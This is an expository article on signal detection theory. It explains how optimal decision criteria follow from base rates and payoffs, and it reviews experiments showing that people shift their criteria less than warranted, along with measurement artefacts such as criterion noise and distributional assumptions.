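# Why people shift their decision criteria less than base rates and payoffs warrant

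## The optimal criterion and what it means to fall short of it

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how observers decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. A radiologist looking for a tumour in a mammogram makes this kind of decision, as does a baggage screener at an X-ray monitor or a laboratory volunteer listening for a faint tone. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory and communications engineering in the 1950s. Psychologists adopted it because a count of errors reflects both how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how much evidence the observer demands before saying "signal", and the theory measures the two separately.

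An observer should demand more evidence before reporting a signal when signals are rare, because a faint impression of one is probably a mistake, and less when missing a signal would be disastrous. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount for each case. People in experiments typically adjust towards it, but not far enough. Researchers call this conservatism, conservative cutoff placement or "sluggish beta". All of these terms describe a distance from the optimum, so this section first defines the optimum.

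### The yes/no task

On each trial of the simplest experiment, the observer sees or hears one stimulus, which contains either a signal or only noise, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether a signal was present. A "yes" to a signal is a hit and a "no" to a signal is a miss. A "yes" to noise is a false alarm and a "no" to noise is a correct rejection. The hit rate (the share of signal trials with a "yes") and the false-alarm rate (the share of noise trials with a "yes") are enough to summarize performance, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

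The theory assumes that the observer represents the strength of the evidence on each trial as a single number, x. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a foggy night on which the sound of footsteps, a trace of cologne and a vague outline combine into one impression that somebody is coming. This number varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, because of randomness in the world and in the nervous system. In the standard version, x follows a normal distribution on noise trials and another with the same spread but a higher mean on signal trials. The two distributions overlap, so no decision rule can avoid all errors.

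Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the means of the signal and noise distributions in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the observer can only guess, and at d′ = 4 the distributions barely overlap. The criterion, c, is the point on the evidence scale above which the observer says "yes", measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two distributions. It is positive when the criterion is strict and negative when it is lenient. Beta, β, is the likelihood ratio of signal to noise at the criterion, which is the height of the signal curve there divided by the height of the noise curve. The neutral criterion is at the midpoint, where the curves cross, so c = 0 and β = 1.

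Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, measure c from the midpoint. Landy measures it from the mean of the noise distribution, which makes every value larger by d′/2. The midpoint is more convenient here because the neutral criterion is then zero at any sensitivity.

An experimenter cannot observe x or c directly but can work back to them from the answers. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal distribution. Then

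d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In Landy's worked example, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 noise trials. The hit and false-alarm rates are 0.783 and 0.35, with z-values of 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is 1.17. The criterion c, measured from the midpoint, is −0.20, so this observer is slightly lenient.

### Deriving the optimal beta

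Suppose the observer knows the base rate (the proportion of trials with a signal) and the payoffs, meaning the gain or loss attached to each of the four outcomes. After seeing x, the observer can compare what each answer would bring on average:

expected payoff of "yes" = P(signal given x) × V(hit) + P(noise given x) × V(false alarm)

expected payoff of "no" = P(signal given x) × V(miss) + P(noise given x) × V(correct rejection)

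Here V is the value of an outcome, with losses negative. "Yes" is the better answer whenever the top line is at least as large as the bottom one. Collecting the signal terms on one side and the noise terms on the other gives this condition for a "yes":

P(signal given x) / P(noise given x) ≥ [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

The left side is the odds of a signal after the evidence has come in. By Bayes' rule these odds equal the likelihood ratio at x multiplied by the odds before any evidence, P(signal)/P(noise). Dividing both sides by those prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left, and what stands on the right is the optimal beta:

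β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

An observer who says "yes" exactly when the likelihood ratio reaches the optimal criterion earns the highest average payoff possible for their sensitivity. Researchers call this benchmark the ideal observer. Payoffs affect the optimal criterion only through the differences between them. Paying one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error therefore sets the same optimum as paying one point for a correct answer and deducting one for an error, since the payoff term is 1 in both cases.

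Landy allows payoffs to be measured in units of psychological utility as well as money. The experimenter calculates the optimal criterion from the points or cents on offer, but participants may also care about something else, such as being right. A criterion that falls short of the experimenter's optimum may therefore be closer to optimal given what the participant values.

To turn β into a position on the evidence scale, place the noise distribution at −d′/2 and the signal distribution at +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is then ½(x + d′/2)² − ½(x − d′/2)². When the squares are multiplied out everything cancels except d′ × x. At the criterion, therefore, ln β = d′ × c, and

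optimal c = ln(optimal β) / d′

Because the optimal criterion c is ln β divided by d′, an observer with poor evidence should shift it further in response to base rates and payoffs than an observer with good evidence. The same optimal β therefore puts the criterion in different places for people with different d′, so comparing their raw c values can mislead. Locke and Robinson recommend comparing ln β instead, or converting everyone's criterion to a common d′.

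### Base rates and payoffs add up

Taking logarithms of the formula for optimal β turns its product into a sum:

ln β = ln[P(noise)/P(signal)] + ln{[V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]}

The base rate and the payoffs each shift the optimal criterion, and the ideal observer adds the two shifts. Their effects are interchangeable, so the optimal criterion is the same whether signals occur on a quarter of the trials with equal payoffs, or on half the trials with payoffs that make it three times as important to be right about noise.

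Further information about the likelihood of a signal shifts the optimal criterion in the same way. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, consider an observer with d′ = 1 for whom a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. With signal and noise equally likely, the optimal β is ½ and the optimal c is −0.693. If the observer also has an imperfect warning light, the optimal c falls to −1.321 when the light comes on and rises to 0.313 when it stays off. Each new value is the old criterion plus another logarithm, the weight of evidence that the light supplies.

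The base-rate and payoff terms often move the optimal criterion in opposite directions. Landy gives the examples of airport screeners and radiologists, who should be stricter because weapons and tumours are rare but more lenient because a miss can do serious harm. If signals occur on a quarter of the trials and being right about a signal is three times as important as being right about noise, the two terms cancel exactly. The neutral criterion is then optimal, so someone who ignored both terms would still perform well.

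The optimal criterion is additive, but people's own criteria need not be, and Landy cites a 2020 experiment in which they were not.

### A signal on one trial in four

In a task with a signal on 25% of trials, equal payoffs and d′ = 1, the optimal β is 3, because the base-rate term is 0.75/0.25 and the payoff term is 1. Since d′ is 1, the optimal c is ln 3, or 1.10.

An observer who makes half the adjustment has a c of half of ln 3, or 0.55, and a β of the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Halfway on the raw β scale would be 2, but the log scale is better because distances on it are proportional to distances along the evidence axis. The hit rate is the area of the signal distribution above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the area of the noise distribution above it.

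| Position of the criterion | β | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Halfway | 1.73 | 0.55 | 48% | 15% |
| Optimal | 3 | 1.10 | 27% | 5.5% |

The ideal observer, in the bottom row, misses almost three signals in four. This is still optimal because the payoffs make a miss no worse than a false alarm and noise trials outnumber signal trials three to one, so a more lenient criterion would add more than one false alarm for every extra hit. Over 400 trials, the neutral observer makes about 123 errors, the halfway observer about 96 and the ideal observer about 89. A person who always said "no" without looking at the stimulus would make 100, fewer than the neutral observer.

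The halfway observer's error also shows in the probability of a signal at each criterion. At the optimal criterion, the likelihood ratio of 3 exactly offsets the prior odds of 1 to 3, so a signal and noise are equally probable. At the halfway criterion, the probability of a signal is only 37%, yet this observer says "yes".

Real participants can shift their criterion much less than halfway to the optimum. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, an experiment on how people learn base rates, the optimal β was also 3, but the mean β was 1.34 under one kind of training and 1.15 under another.

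### Under-adjustment in both directions

Under-adjustment means placing the criterion between the neutral position and the optimal one. Whether this makes a person too strict or too lenient depends on where the optimum lies. In the 25% example, the optimum is strict, so a person who under-adjusts is too lenient and raises too many false alarms. In Meyer and Kuchar's example without the warning light, the optimum is lenient, and the ideal observer has a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. A person who goes only halfway to the optimum, to c = −0.35, has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 44%. This person is too strict and misses signals worth catching, although the same habit could be behind both errors.

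Some criteria that fall short of the optimum do not fit the definition of under-adjustment, because they lie on the wrong side of neutral. Locke and Robinson reanalysed a task in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high tone. Sensitivity was about 3.5, so the optimal c was −0.4. The control group's average was −0.13, which is under-adjustment. The average for participants with symptoms of anxiety or low mood was 0.05, so that group had on average moved slightly away from the better-paid answer.

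When base rates and payoffs favor opposite responses, a person who underweights one of them can end up with a criterion that isn't between neutral and optimal. Suppose one bag in a thousand contains a weapon, and it is a hundred times as important to be right about an armed bag as about a harmless one. The base rate contributes ln 999, or 6.91, and the payoffs contribute −ln 100, or −4.61. They sum to 2.30, so the optimal β is about 10. A screener who gives the base rate its full weight and the payoffs half of theirs arrives at a β of about 100, which is far stricter than the optimum. A screener who instead halves the base-rate term and gives the payoffs full weight arrives at about 0.32, which is lenient even though the optimum is strict. Such uneven weighting occurred in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, where participants shifted their criteria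 less than was optimal, and shifted them less in response to cues about reward than to cues about which stimulus to expect. An experiment can avoid the problem by varying only one of the two terms and holding the other at its neutral value.

### What "conservative" means

The word "conservative" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature because it has at least three meanings.

Writers on under-adjustment call a criterion "conservative" when it stays near neutral. *Reward Sensitivity and Noise Contribute to Negative Affective Bias*, for example, describes conservatism as a decision criterion close to the neutral location. Elsewhere, "conservative" means reluctant to say "yes". *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions* labels every β above 1 conservative and every β below 1 liberal. Landy uses the word both ways within one chapter. The halfway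 observer in the 25% task is conservative in both senses, but the ideal observer, who is even more reluctant to say "yes", is conservative only in the second. The terms "strict" and "lenient" express the second meaning without the ambiguity.

In research on probability judgement, conservative people revise their beliefs too little when evidence arrives. Someone who thinks signal and noise equally likely, and then sees evidence nine times as probable under signal, should move to 90%. A person who moves only to 75% has treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as though it were 3. By itself, this kind of conservatism produces over-adjustment of the criterion. If the same person does the 25% task with a correct belief about the base rate, they will say "yes" only when the likelihood ratio seems to be at least 3. For them, that takes an actual ratio of 9, so their criterion goes to c = 2.20, twice as far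 out as it should be. A distorted probability produces under-adjustment only if the distortion affects the base rate itself, for example by making 25% seem closer to 50%.

"Sluggish beta" is the less ambiguous name, although it suggests that the shifts are slow, when in fact they are small. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a 2022 preprint on people who work with automated alarms, uses "sluggish" for criterion shifts that go in the right direction but are smaller than optimal. The origin of the name is unclear. Meyer and Kuchar credit the 2013 edition of *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, a textbook by Wickens and colleagues. But Chi and Drury (1998), in *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, had already adjusted a model of inspectors' choices to allow for "the sluggish beta phenomenon". Their abstract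 doesn't explain the phrase, so their readers probably knew it already.

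## How far people's criteria fall short in experiments

### The first experiments

Psychologists noticed that people adjust their criteria too little almost as soon as they began to use signal detection theory. Tanner reported it in 1956 among listeners trying to detect faint sounds. Green and Swets described it in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, writing that an observer "tends to avoid extreme criteria" (quoted in Kantner, Vettel and Miller's 2015 paper, *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*). They suspected that people dislike giving the same answer on nearly every trial. Volunteers also know that the experimenter is studying their hearing, and might feel irresponsible giving answers they could have given without listening.

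Ulehla (1966), in *Optimality of perceptual decision criteria*, found the same shortfall when people judged the tilt of a line. He attributed it to beliefs about the base rate that lag behind the true one. Maddox and Bohil (1998), in *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories*, described a criterion short of the optimum as the typical result of this early work. But they had doubts about the methods, because many of the studies averaged the data of inexperienced observers. An average can mislead, since a group mean halfway to the optimum could come from people who all go halfway, or from a mixture of people who go all the way and people who don't move.

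Healy and Kubovy also tested criterion shifts in tasks that weren't perceptual. In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (1977), they showed people five-digit numbers and asked them either whether they had seen the number before or whether it was the height of a man or a woman. Participants shifted their criteria with the base rate in the height task but not in the memory task.

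The shortfall could not have arisen because remembering the numbers left people too busy to keep track of how many old ones had come up. Healy and Kubovy (1978), in *The effects of payoffs and prior probabilities on indices of performance*, still found a shortfall in a condition with nothing to remember. As Kantner and colleagues describe it, participants studied rows of dashes and then took an ordinary recognition test. The experimenters told them the base rate of "old" items in each block and that they would have no memories to go on, so the best policy was to give the more common answer every time. Participants shifted slightly more than people who had studied real items, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their criteria were still short of the optimum.

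The height task became the model for later work because the experimenter draws the numbers from known distributions and therefore knows exactly where the optimum lies. In *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules* (1981), Healy and Kubovy set the two distributions one standard deviation apart, so that a person who used the numbers perfectly would have a d′ of 1. Each participant worked through several conditions, in which the base rates, the payoffs or both favoured one answer. Correct answers earned different amounts and errors cost nothing. Criteria fell between neutral and optimal in all three kinds of condition, and they came closer to the optimum for base rates than for payoffs, although the optimum was the same for both. Stevenson, Busemeyer and Naylor reanalysed the data in 1991 and found some support for the idea that people add the two influences together,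 as the ideal observer does. (Healy and Kubovy also used the task to test whether people match their answers to the base rates.)

### Three-to-one cues

Some of the most detailed recent measurements are in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, which Zheng, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev published in April 2026. They recruited 319 people online. On each trial, two squares appeared side by side for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 white dots and one with 85, and the participant said which had more. The theory applies unchanged to this task, with "left" in place of "no" and "right" in place of "yes".

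An on-screen cue gave participants a reason to favour one side. Expectation cues indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Reward cues offered three points for a correct answer on one side and one point on the other. Errors lost no points with either kind of cue, so the optimal β was 3 when the cue favoured the left and ⅓ when it favoured the right. The cue came before the dots in some blocks and after them in others. Each participant did 150 trials in each of the four conditions, a third of them with a neutral cue, and received a bonus that depended on the points earned. Participants were not told whether each answer was right.

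Zheng and colleagues calculated each participant's optimal criterion by dividing ln 3 by that participant's d′ under the cue. The table gives the absolute values of the medians.

| Cue | Side favoured | Observed c | Optimal c | Share of the optimal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation, before the dots | Left | 0.58 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Expectation, before the dots | Right | 0.55 | 0.79 | 70% |
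| Expectation, after the dots | Left | 0.75 | 0.95 | 79% |
| Expectation, after the dots | Right | 0.67 | 0.91 | 74% |
| Reward, before the dots | Left | 0.19 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Reward, before the dots | Right | 0.23 | 0.67 | 34% |
| Reward, after the dots | Left | 0.30 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Reward, after the dots | Right | 0.23 | 0.74 | 31% |

The shares in the last column are ratios of medians, so they describe a typical participant only roughly. By this measure, people made about three quarters of the optimal shift when the cue was about likelihood and about a third when it was about reward. All eight shortfalls were far too large to be due to chance.

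The researchers preregistered rules for excluding careless participants, but applied them to each condition separately instead of to each person's data as a whole, because the original rules kept some people with a negative d′. They report the same conclusions under the original rules. Sensitivity was lower under most of the biased cues than under neutral ones, as one would expect if a shifted criterion varies from trial to trial. A lower d′ makes the calculated optimum more extreme, so some of the shortfall in the table may come from this variation.

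### When the cue overstates the odds

The expectation cues were less accurate than stated. "Three times more likely" means that the cue should be right on 75% of trials, but it was right on only 66%. Zheng and colleagues did this to have enough trials on which the cue was wrong.

The true odds of 0.66 to 0.34 give an optimal β of 1.94 rather than 3. The optimal criterion is proportional to the logarithm of β, which falls from 1.10 to 0.66, so each optimum in the first four rows of the table shrinks to 60% of the value shown. The new optima are 0.46, 0.48, 0.57 and 0.55. The observed criteria were 0.58, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.67, so participants adjusted between 15% and 31% more than the true odds warranted.

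This doesn't refute the claim that they under-adjusted to what they had been told. The experimenters had told them the odds were three to one, and they got no feedback to contradict it. Given that information, their criteria should have been further out. But shifting further would have lost them points, so their caution didn't lower their earnings. They also may never have quite believed the cue. Someone who thought it was right 68% to 70% of the time, and adjusted fully to that belief, would have put the criterion where these participants put it. Zheng and colleagues point out that criteria were the same in the first and second halves of the experiment. That is evidence against people gradually learning that the cue was less reliable than they had been told, but they could have discounted it from the start.

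So the experiment is weaker evidence that people under-adjust to base rates than its tiny p-values make it appear. The reward cues don't have this problem, because the points were exactly as announced. With those cues, people shifted their criteria only about a third as far as the payoffs warranted.

People who learn a base rate from experience may shift their criteria less than people who read it on a screen. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, participants made 27% of the optimal shift on the log scale under one kind of training and 13% under the other.

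### Payoffs and base rates

Experiments regularly find that people shift their criteria more in response to base rates than to payoffs. In the dot experiment, the average distance between a participant's criterion under left-favouring and right-favouring cues was about 1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations for base-rate cues and about 0.7 to 0.9 for reward cues, even though the true odds justified a smaller shift than the rewards did. Healy and Kubovy found the same ordering in 1981 with numbers and accurate base rates, and Zheng and colleagues describe their own result as a replication of many others. The usual explanation is that people want to be right as well as to earn points, and only responding to base rates helps them do both.

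The ordering is not universal. The exceptions come from Michael Miller's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which studies criterion shifts mostly through recognition memory. In one experiment, Kantner and colleagues had students study computer-generated human figures and then pick them out from new ones. In the payoff task, a correct answer earned 10 cents, one kind of error cost 20 cents and the other cost nothing, so the optimal β was 3 or ⅓. In the base-rate task, either 70% or 30% of the test figures had been studied, so the optimal β was 0.43 or 2.33. Students who did both tasks shifted their criteria by nearly the same amount in each. Without feedback, they shifted by 1.00 for payoffs and 0.99 for base rates, and with feedback they shifted by 1.92 and 1.84. But the optimal shift in log β was about 30% larger for payoffs than for base rates, so relative to the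 optimum, people still gave payoffs somewhat less weight.

*Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) reports a clearer reversal. One group of 39 people took recognition tests for faces with unequal payoffs, and another group of 39 took them with unequal base rates. The optimal β was the same for both. The mean distance between strict and lenient criteria was 2.00 in the payoff group and 1.27 in the base-rate group. But the payoff group earned between $5 and $30 a session depending on performance, while everyone in the base-rate group got $10. Layher and colleagues think the money made the difference, but acknowledge that this needs a separate test. The comparison is less well controlled than in the dot experiment, where the same people worked for the same kind of bonus under both cues. Still, the result suggests that enough money can outweigh whatever normally makes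 people respond less to payoffs.

### Weak evidence makes the shortfall larger

Layher and colleagues also varied how well people could remember the faces by showing each one either once or five times. People should shift their criteria much further when their memories are poor, but the participants didn't. The table compares the observed distance between the strict and lenient criteria with the optimal distance, calculated here from the average d′ in each condition.

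| Condition | Average d′ | Optimal distance | Observed distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, faces shown once | 0.41 | 5.36 | 2.03 | 38% |
| Payoffs, faces shown five times | 0.87 | 2.53 | 1.98 | 78% |
| Base rates, faces shown once | 0.27 | 8.14 | 1.20 | 15% |
| Base rates, faces shown five times | 0.85 | 2.59 | 1.35 | 52% |

In the payoff group, sensitivity (d′) more than doubled while people's criteria hardly changed. The share of the optimal shift that they made doubled only because the optimum had moved closer to those criteria. No single percentage can therefore describe how far people fall short, because the figure depends on the sensitivity at which it was measured.

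An observer with average memory and an average criterion in the first row would have earned more by ignoring the faces and always saying "new" when a false alarm was the costly error. The mean c in that condition was 1.03, which at a d′ of 0.41 produces hits on about 20% of the old faces and false alarms on about 11% of the new ones. With 5 cents for a correct answer and a 10-cent penalty for a false alarm, the observer would earn 2.2 cents a trial, compared with 2.5 cents for saying "new" every time.

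Kantner and colleagues made the task almost impossible by using figures so alike that the average d′ in the first experiment was 0.13. With a d′ that low, the optimal criterion when 70% of the figures are old is more than six standard deviations from neutral, which in practice means answering "old" every time. The researchers advised the 112 students to give the more common answer whenever they were unsure. Without feedback, the students' mean criteria were 0.27 when old figures were rare and −0.34 when they were common. Feedback after every trial roughly doubled the shift, with mean criteria of 0.69 and −0.59.

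The same students also acted as a security patrol, with the figures they had studied as suspects. In some blocks, they were told that a suspect would only be questioned, so they must not miss one. In others, they were told that a suspect would be hunted down and probably injured, so they must not accuse anyone innocent. Students without feedback still accused 39% of the innocent when false accusation was the serious error, and missed 31% of the suspects when missing one was. They shifted their criteria no more than they did when given only percentages.

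In the patrol task, feedback made people stricter about calling a figure a suspect in the blocks where missing one was the more serious error, so they missed more suspects. Only 30% of the figures were suspects, and Kantner and colleagues think that people learned this from the feedback and began to favor the answer that was more often right. When they raised the proportion to 50% in the next experiment, the effect reversed.

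In their last experiment, Kantner and colleagues removed the evidence altogether. They told 91 students that an equipment failure had kept the students from studying the suspects, that a figure's looks would not help, and that they could only go by the kind of patrol. Among students who had already done an ordinary patrol, the distance between the two criteria was about three times as large as before. Among those who did the version without evidence first, it was hardly larger than in the ordinary version. Even where the shifts were largest, students made many avoidable errors. Some said afterwards that they had judged by appearance despite the instructions, since they had "nothing else to go on".

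These results support Green and Swets's old suggestion that people are unwilling to ignore the signal, but they explain under-adjustment in general less convincingly. When d′ is near zero, the optimal policy is to stop doing the task and give the same response on every trial, and a volunteer may reasonably suppose that the experimenter wants something else. Kantner and colleagues answer that few people would give up money merely to vary their responses, and the students kept making costly errors when each one lost them 20 cents. This addresses boredom, but it doesn't entirely rule out that participants felt they ought to be trying, which Green and Swets also had in mind.

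### Observers who over-adjust

Maddox and Bohil's own experiment had the opposite result. Their observers sorted circles or rectangles into two categories. The shapes in each category varied in two dimensions, such as height and width, and the best boundary between the categories was a curve. The ratio of the two base rates was one to one, two to one or three to one. Observers practised over several sessions, and Maddox and Bohil fitted models to each person's data separately, leaving the observer's effective belief about the base rates free to vary.

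Every observer responded to the base rates, and a model in which observers ignored them fit the data badly. But most observers behaved as if the difference between the base rates were larger than it was. When the ratio was three to one, their β was above 3. Maddox (1995) found the same in many observers when the boundaries were simpler and straight, although a large number of observers in that study were at the optimum.

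It's hard to say which feature of these experiments produces the overshoot, because they differ from the earlier ones in several ways. The stimuli had two dimensions instead of one, the observers had far more practice, and the analysis dealt with individuals rather than averages. Payoffs were equal, so the findings are not evidence against under-adjustment to payoffs. They do show that people tend to under-adjust to base rates only in certain tasks, so a theory that makes under-adjustment inevitable must be wrong.

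### Differences between people

In these experiments, people vary widely around the average criterion shift. Aminoff and colleagues (2012), in *Individual differences in shifting decision criterion*, gave 95 people recognition tests for words and for faces in which the base rate of old items alternated between 30% and 70%. The participants knew about the changes. Some shifted between a very strict and a very lenient criterion, and others did not shift at all.

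People who shifted more on the word test also tended to shift more on the face test, with a correlation of 0.58, whereas the ability to tell old from new on one test predicted very little about the other. *Not All People Are Cut Out for Strategic Criterion Shifting* (Miller and Kantner, 2020) compares two of these participants. One was strict by habit, which made their criterion nearly optimal when old items were rare, but they kept the same criterion when old items became common. Over the whole test, that person made many more errors than the other, who had a much worse memory but shifted almost optimally.

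Miller and Kantner conclude that "people under-adjust" is a misleading generalisation, and that researchers should ask why some people approach the optimum while others don't shift. They have a point about the averages, which people who don't shift pull down. But nearly everybody else in the data they use fell short as well. Only one person out of 95 reached the optimum in both conditions of either test.

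Layher and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tested whether the tendency lasts. In their ten-session experiments, which lasted up to six weeks, the median correlation between people's shifts in one session and the next was 0.75 in the payoff group and 0.83 in the base-rate group. The size of people's shifts was at least as stable as their tendency to be strict or lenient when neither is an advantage, and the two were unrelated. The average shift changed a little with practice. In the payoff group, the distance between criteria rose from 1.51 in the first session to 2.11 in the second, after people had seen what they earned, and then levelled off. A few participants were still barely shifting in the tenth session, although it had cost them money every time.

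The tendency also carries over from memory to perception when the tasks are similar. Frithsen, Kantner and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-task and cross-manipulation stability in shifting the decision criterion*, found that shifts in a memory test for words correlated at 0.53 with shifts in spotting a faint white blob and at 0.64 with shifts in judging the orientation of a pattern. But the correlation between a memory test for faces and the blob task was only 0.17. Layher and colleagues suspected that differences in design explained the low correlation, since the faces stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds and the blobs for less than 0.35. They therefore used the same photographs, timing and payoffs for a memory task, in which participants decided whether they had seen a scene before, and a visual task, in which they decided whether there was a person in it. Among 172 people, the shifts in the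 two tasks correlated at 0.68 in the first session and 0.78 in the second. The correlations for d′ were only 0.14 and 0.17, so general skill at the tasks cannot explain the agreement.

Nobody has found which characteristics predict how well a person shifts criteria. Aminoff and colleagues measured over 50 characteristics of each participant and reported that a regression on sets of them accounted for more than half the variation in shifting. With 95 participants and so many candidate predictors, such a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Layher and colleagues tried to replicate three of the predictors (a taste for fun, a verbal style of thinking and negative mood) and replicated none. They also found no reliable link between shifting and risk-taking, working memory, self-control, task-switching or reported effort.

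Miller's group believes that poor shifters are able to shift their criteria but unwilling to. The best evidence comes from confidence ratings. A person who reserves "highly confident" for the strongest impressions is using an extreme criterion, and Layher and colleagues found that poor shifters still tended to do this. Miller and Kantner describe a similar result from an eyewitness experiment by Mickes and colleagues (2017). Witnesses who rated their choices as 100% certain hardly ever picked an innocent person from the line-up, but other witnesses, who were told to pick somebody only if they were 100% certain, did so much more often. Zheng and colleagues' participants also set their high-confidence criteria further apart than their criteria under any cue.

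The idea that people are unwilling to shift their criteria is still an inference from what they can do in a different task. Someone who has never realized that the common answer is the best guess would produce the same data. A person's willingness is not fixed either. In the patrol without suspects, 16 students eliminated one or both kinds of grave error, compared with two in the ordinary patrol, and 13 of the 16 had done the ordinary patrol first. Feedback, money and the wording of the task also change how far people shift. A person's rank among others in the same situation is the main thing that stays stable.

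## Whether the shortfall is an artefact of measurement

Because researchers calculate the criterion from hit and false-alarm rates, some of the shortfall could come from the calculation. Multiplying the formula for d′ by the formula for c gives

ln β = ½ × [z(false-alarm rate)² − z(hit rate)²]

The ideal observer in the 25% task has z-values of about −0.60 for hits and −1.60 for false alarms. Half the difference between their squares is 1.10, which matches the expected value of ln 3.

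The formula uses the function z, which comes from the normal distribution, so it gives the right answer only if the evidence is normally distributed. The evidence must also have the same spread on signal and noise trials, and the criterion must stay fixed for the whole block. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to check these assumptions, because almost any pair of rates gives a plausible d′ and c. Swets argued in 1986 that every index of this kind implies some model of the evidence, even those chosen in the hope of assuming less.

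### Evidence with the wrong distribution

Maloney and Thomas argued against the first assumption in *Distributional assumptions and observed conservatism in the theory of signal detectability* (1991). Hit and false-alarm rates are areas under the two curves, while β is a ratio of their heights, so a researcher has to know the shape of the curves to calculate β from the rates. If the researcher assumes the wrong shape, an observer who is exactly at the optimum can appear to fall short of it.

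If the evidence follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one but has heavier tails, β is H(1 − H) / [F(1 − F)], where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate (Kornbrot, 2005, *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*). In the 25% task, an ideal observer with moderate sensitivity would then have a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, which gives a β of 3. The normal formula gives a β of 2.42 for the same rates, so on the log scale this ideal observer would seem to have made only 81% of the optimal shift. The figure stays between 80% and 85% for any d′ from about 0.5 to 2.3.

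Kornbrot applied both formulas to data J. D. Balakrishnan published in 1999. Four observers judged whether lines were short or long. After a neutral condition, long lines became three times as frequent for two of them, and three times as important to get right for the other two. With "long" as the signal, the optimal ln β was −1.10.

| Observer | Reason to favour "long" | ln β, neutral condition (normal) | ln β, biased condition (normal) | ln β, biased condition (logistic) |
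|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base rate | 0.12 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| B | Base rate | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| C | Payoffs | −0.53 | −0.62 | −0.77 |
| D | Payoffs | −0.12 | −1.08 | −1.31 |

The logistic values are 21% to 29% larger. This moves observer D from just short of the optimum to beyond it, but observer A still makes only about a quarter of the optimal shift, and observer B still shifts in the wrong direction. The two distributions fit the observers' confidence ratings about equally well. Kornbrot prefers the logistic one because it doesn't need a separate parameter for unequal spread.

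Heavier tails are only one way the evidence could depart from a normal distribution. If the evidence were spread evenly over a limited range, an ideal observer looking for rare signals might make no false alarms, and the normal formula would give an infinite β. Wrongly assuming a normal distribution can therefore hide a real shortfall as well as create the appearance of one.

If signal evidence has a standard deviation s times that of noise evidence, the usual formula for ln β gives the true value plus ln s, wherever the criterion is. In recognition memory, s is often about 1.25, according to figures cited in *Signal detection with criterion noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009). Since ln 1.25 is 0.22, an observer whose ln β is optimal at 1.10 in one condition and −1.10 in another would appear to have values of 1.32 and −0.88. The observer would seem to adjust too much in one direction and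 too little in the other, but the distance between the two values would still be 2.20. Unequal spread therefore can't explain why people fall short in both directions, and it doesn't affect experiments that measure the whole distance in ln β.

### A criterion that wobbles

People may also fail to keep their criterion in one place. Suppose that it varies from trial to trial around an average position c₀, with a standard deviation of σ, independently of the evidence. The observer says "yes" when x is greater than c₀ plus the wobble on that trial, which is the same as saying "yes" when x minus the wobble is greater than c₀. The evidence has a variance of 1, so x minus the wobble has a variance of 1 + σ². Both z-values therefore shrink by the same factor:

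z(hit rate) = (d′/2 − c₀) / √(1 + σ²)

z(false-alarm rate) = (−d′/2 − c₀) / √(1 + σ²)

Putting these into the usual formulas gives

estimated d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

estimated c = c₀ / √(1 + σ²)

estimated ln β = d′ × c₀ / (1 + σ²)

Trial-to-trial variation in the criterion lowers the estimate of d′ and pulls the estimated criterion towards zero. The lower d′ also makes the calculated optimum more extreme. An observer whose average criterion equals the optimum for a fixed criterion will therefore appear to make only 1/(1 + σ²) of the optimal shift, where σ² is the variance of the criterion divided by that of the sensory noise.

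Suppose that in the 25% task the true d′ is 1 and the criterion wobbles from trial to trial by as much as the evidence varies (σ = 1). If the observer's average criterion is 1.10, the researcher will estimate it at 0.78 and calculate an optimum of 1.55, so the observer will seem to have shifted only half as far as the optimum.

At least part of this shortfall is real. Over 400 trials, this observer makes about 105 errors, five more than someone who always says "no". Moving the average criterion out to 2.20 would reduce the errors to about 97, and the researcher would then find the criterion exactly at the optimum. So the wobble creates an apparent shortfall only in people who don't allow for it. Benjamin and colleagues call such a person "semi-ideal", which means ideal except that they are unaware of their own criterion noise.

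Criterion noise with a σ of 0.58 could make a semi-ideal person appear to make only three quarters of the warranted shift. For that person to appear to make only a third of it, σ would have to be 1.41, so the criterion would vary more than the evidence itself.

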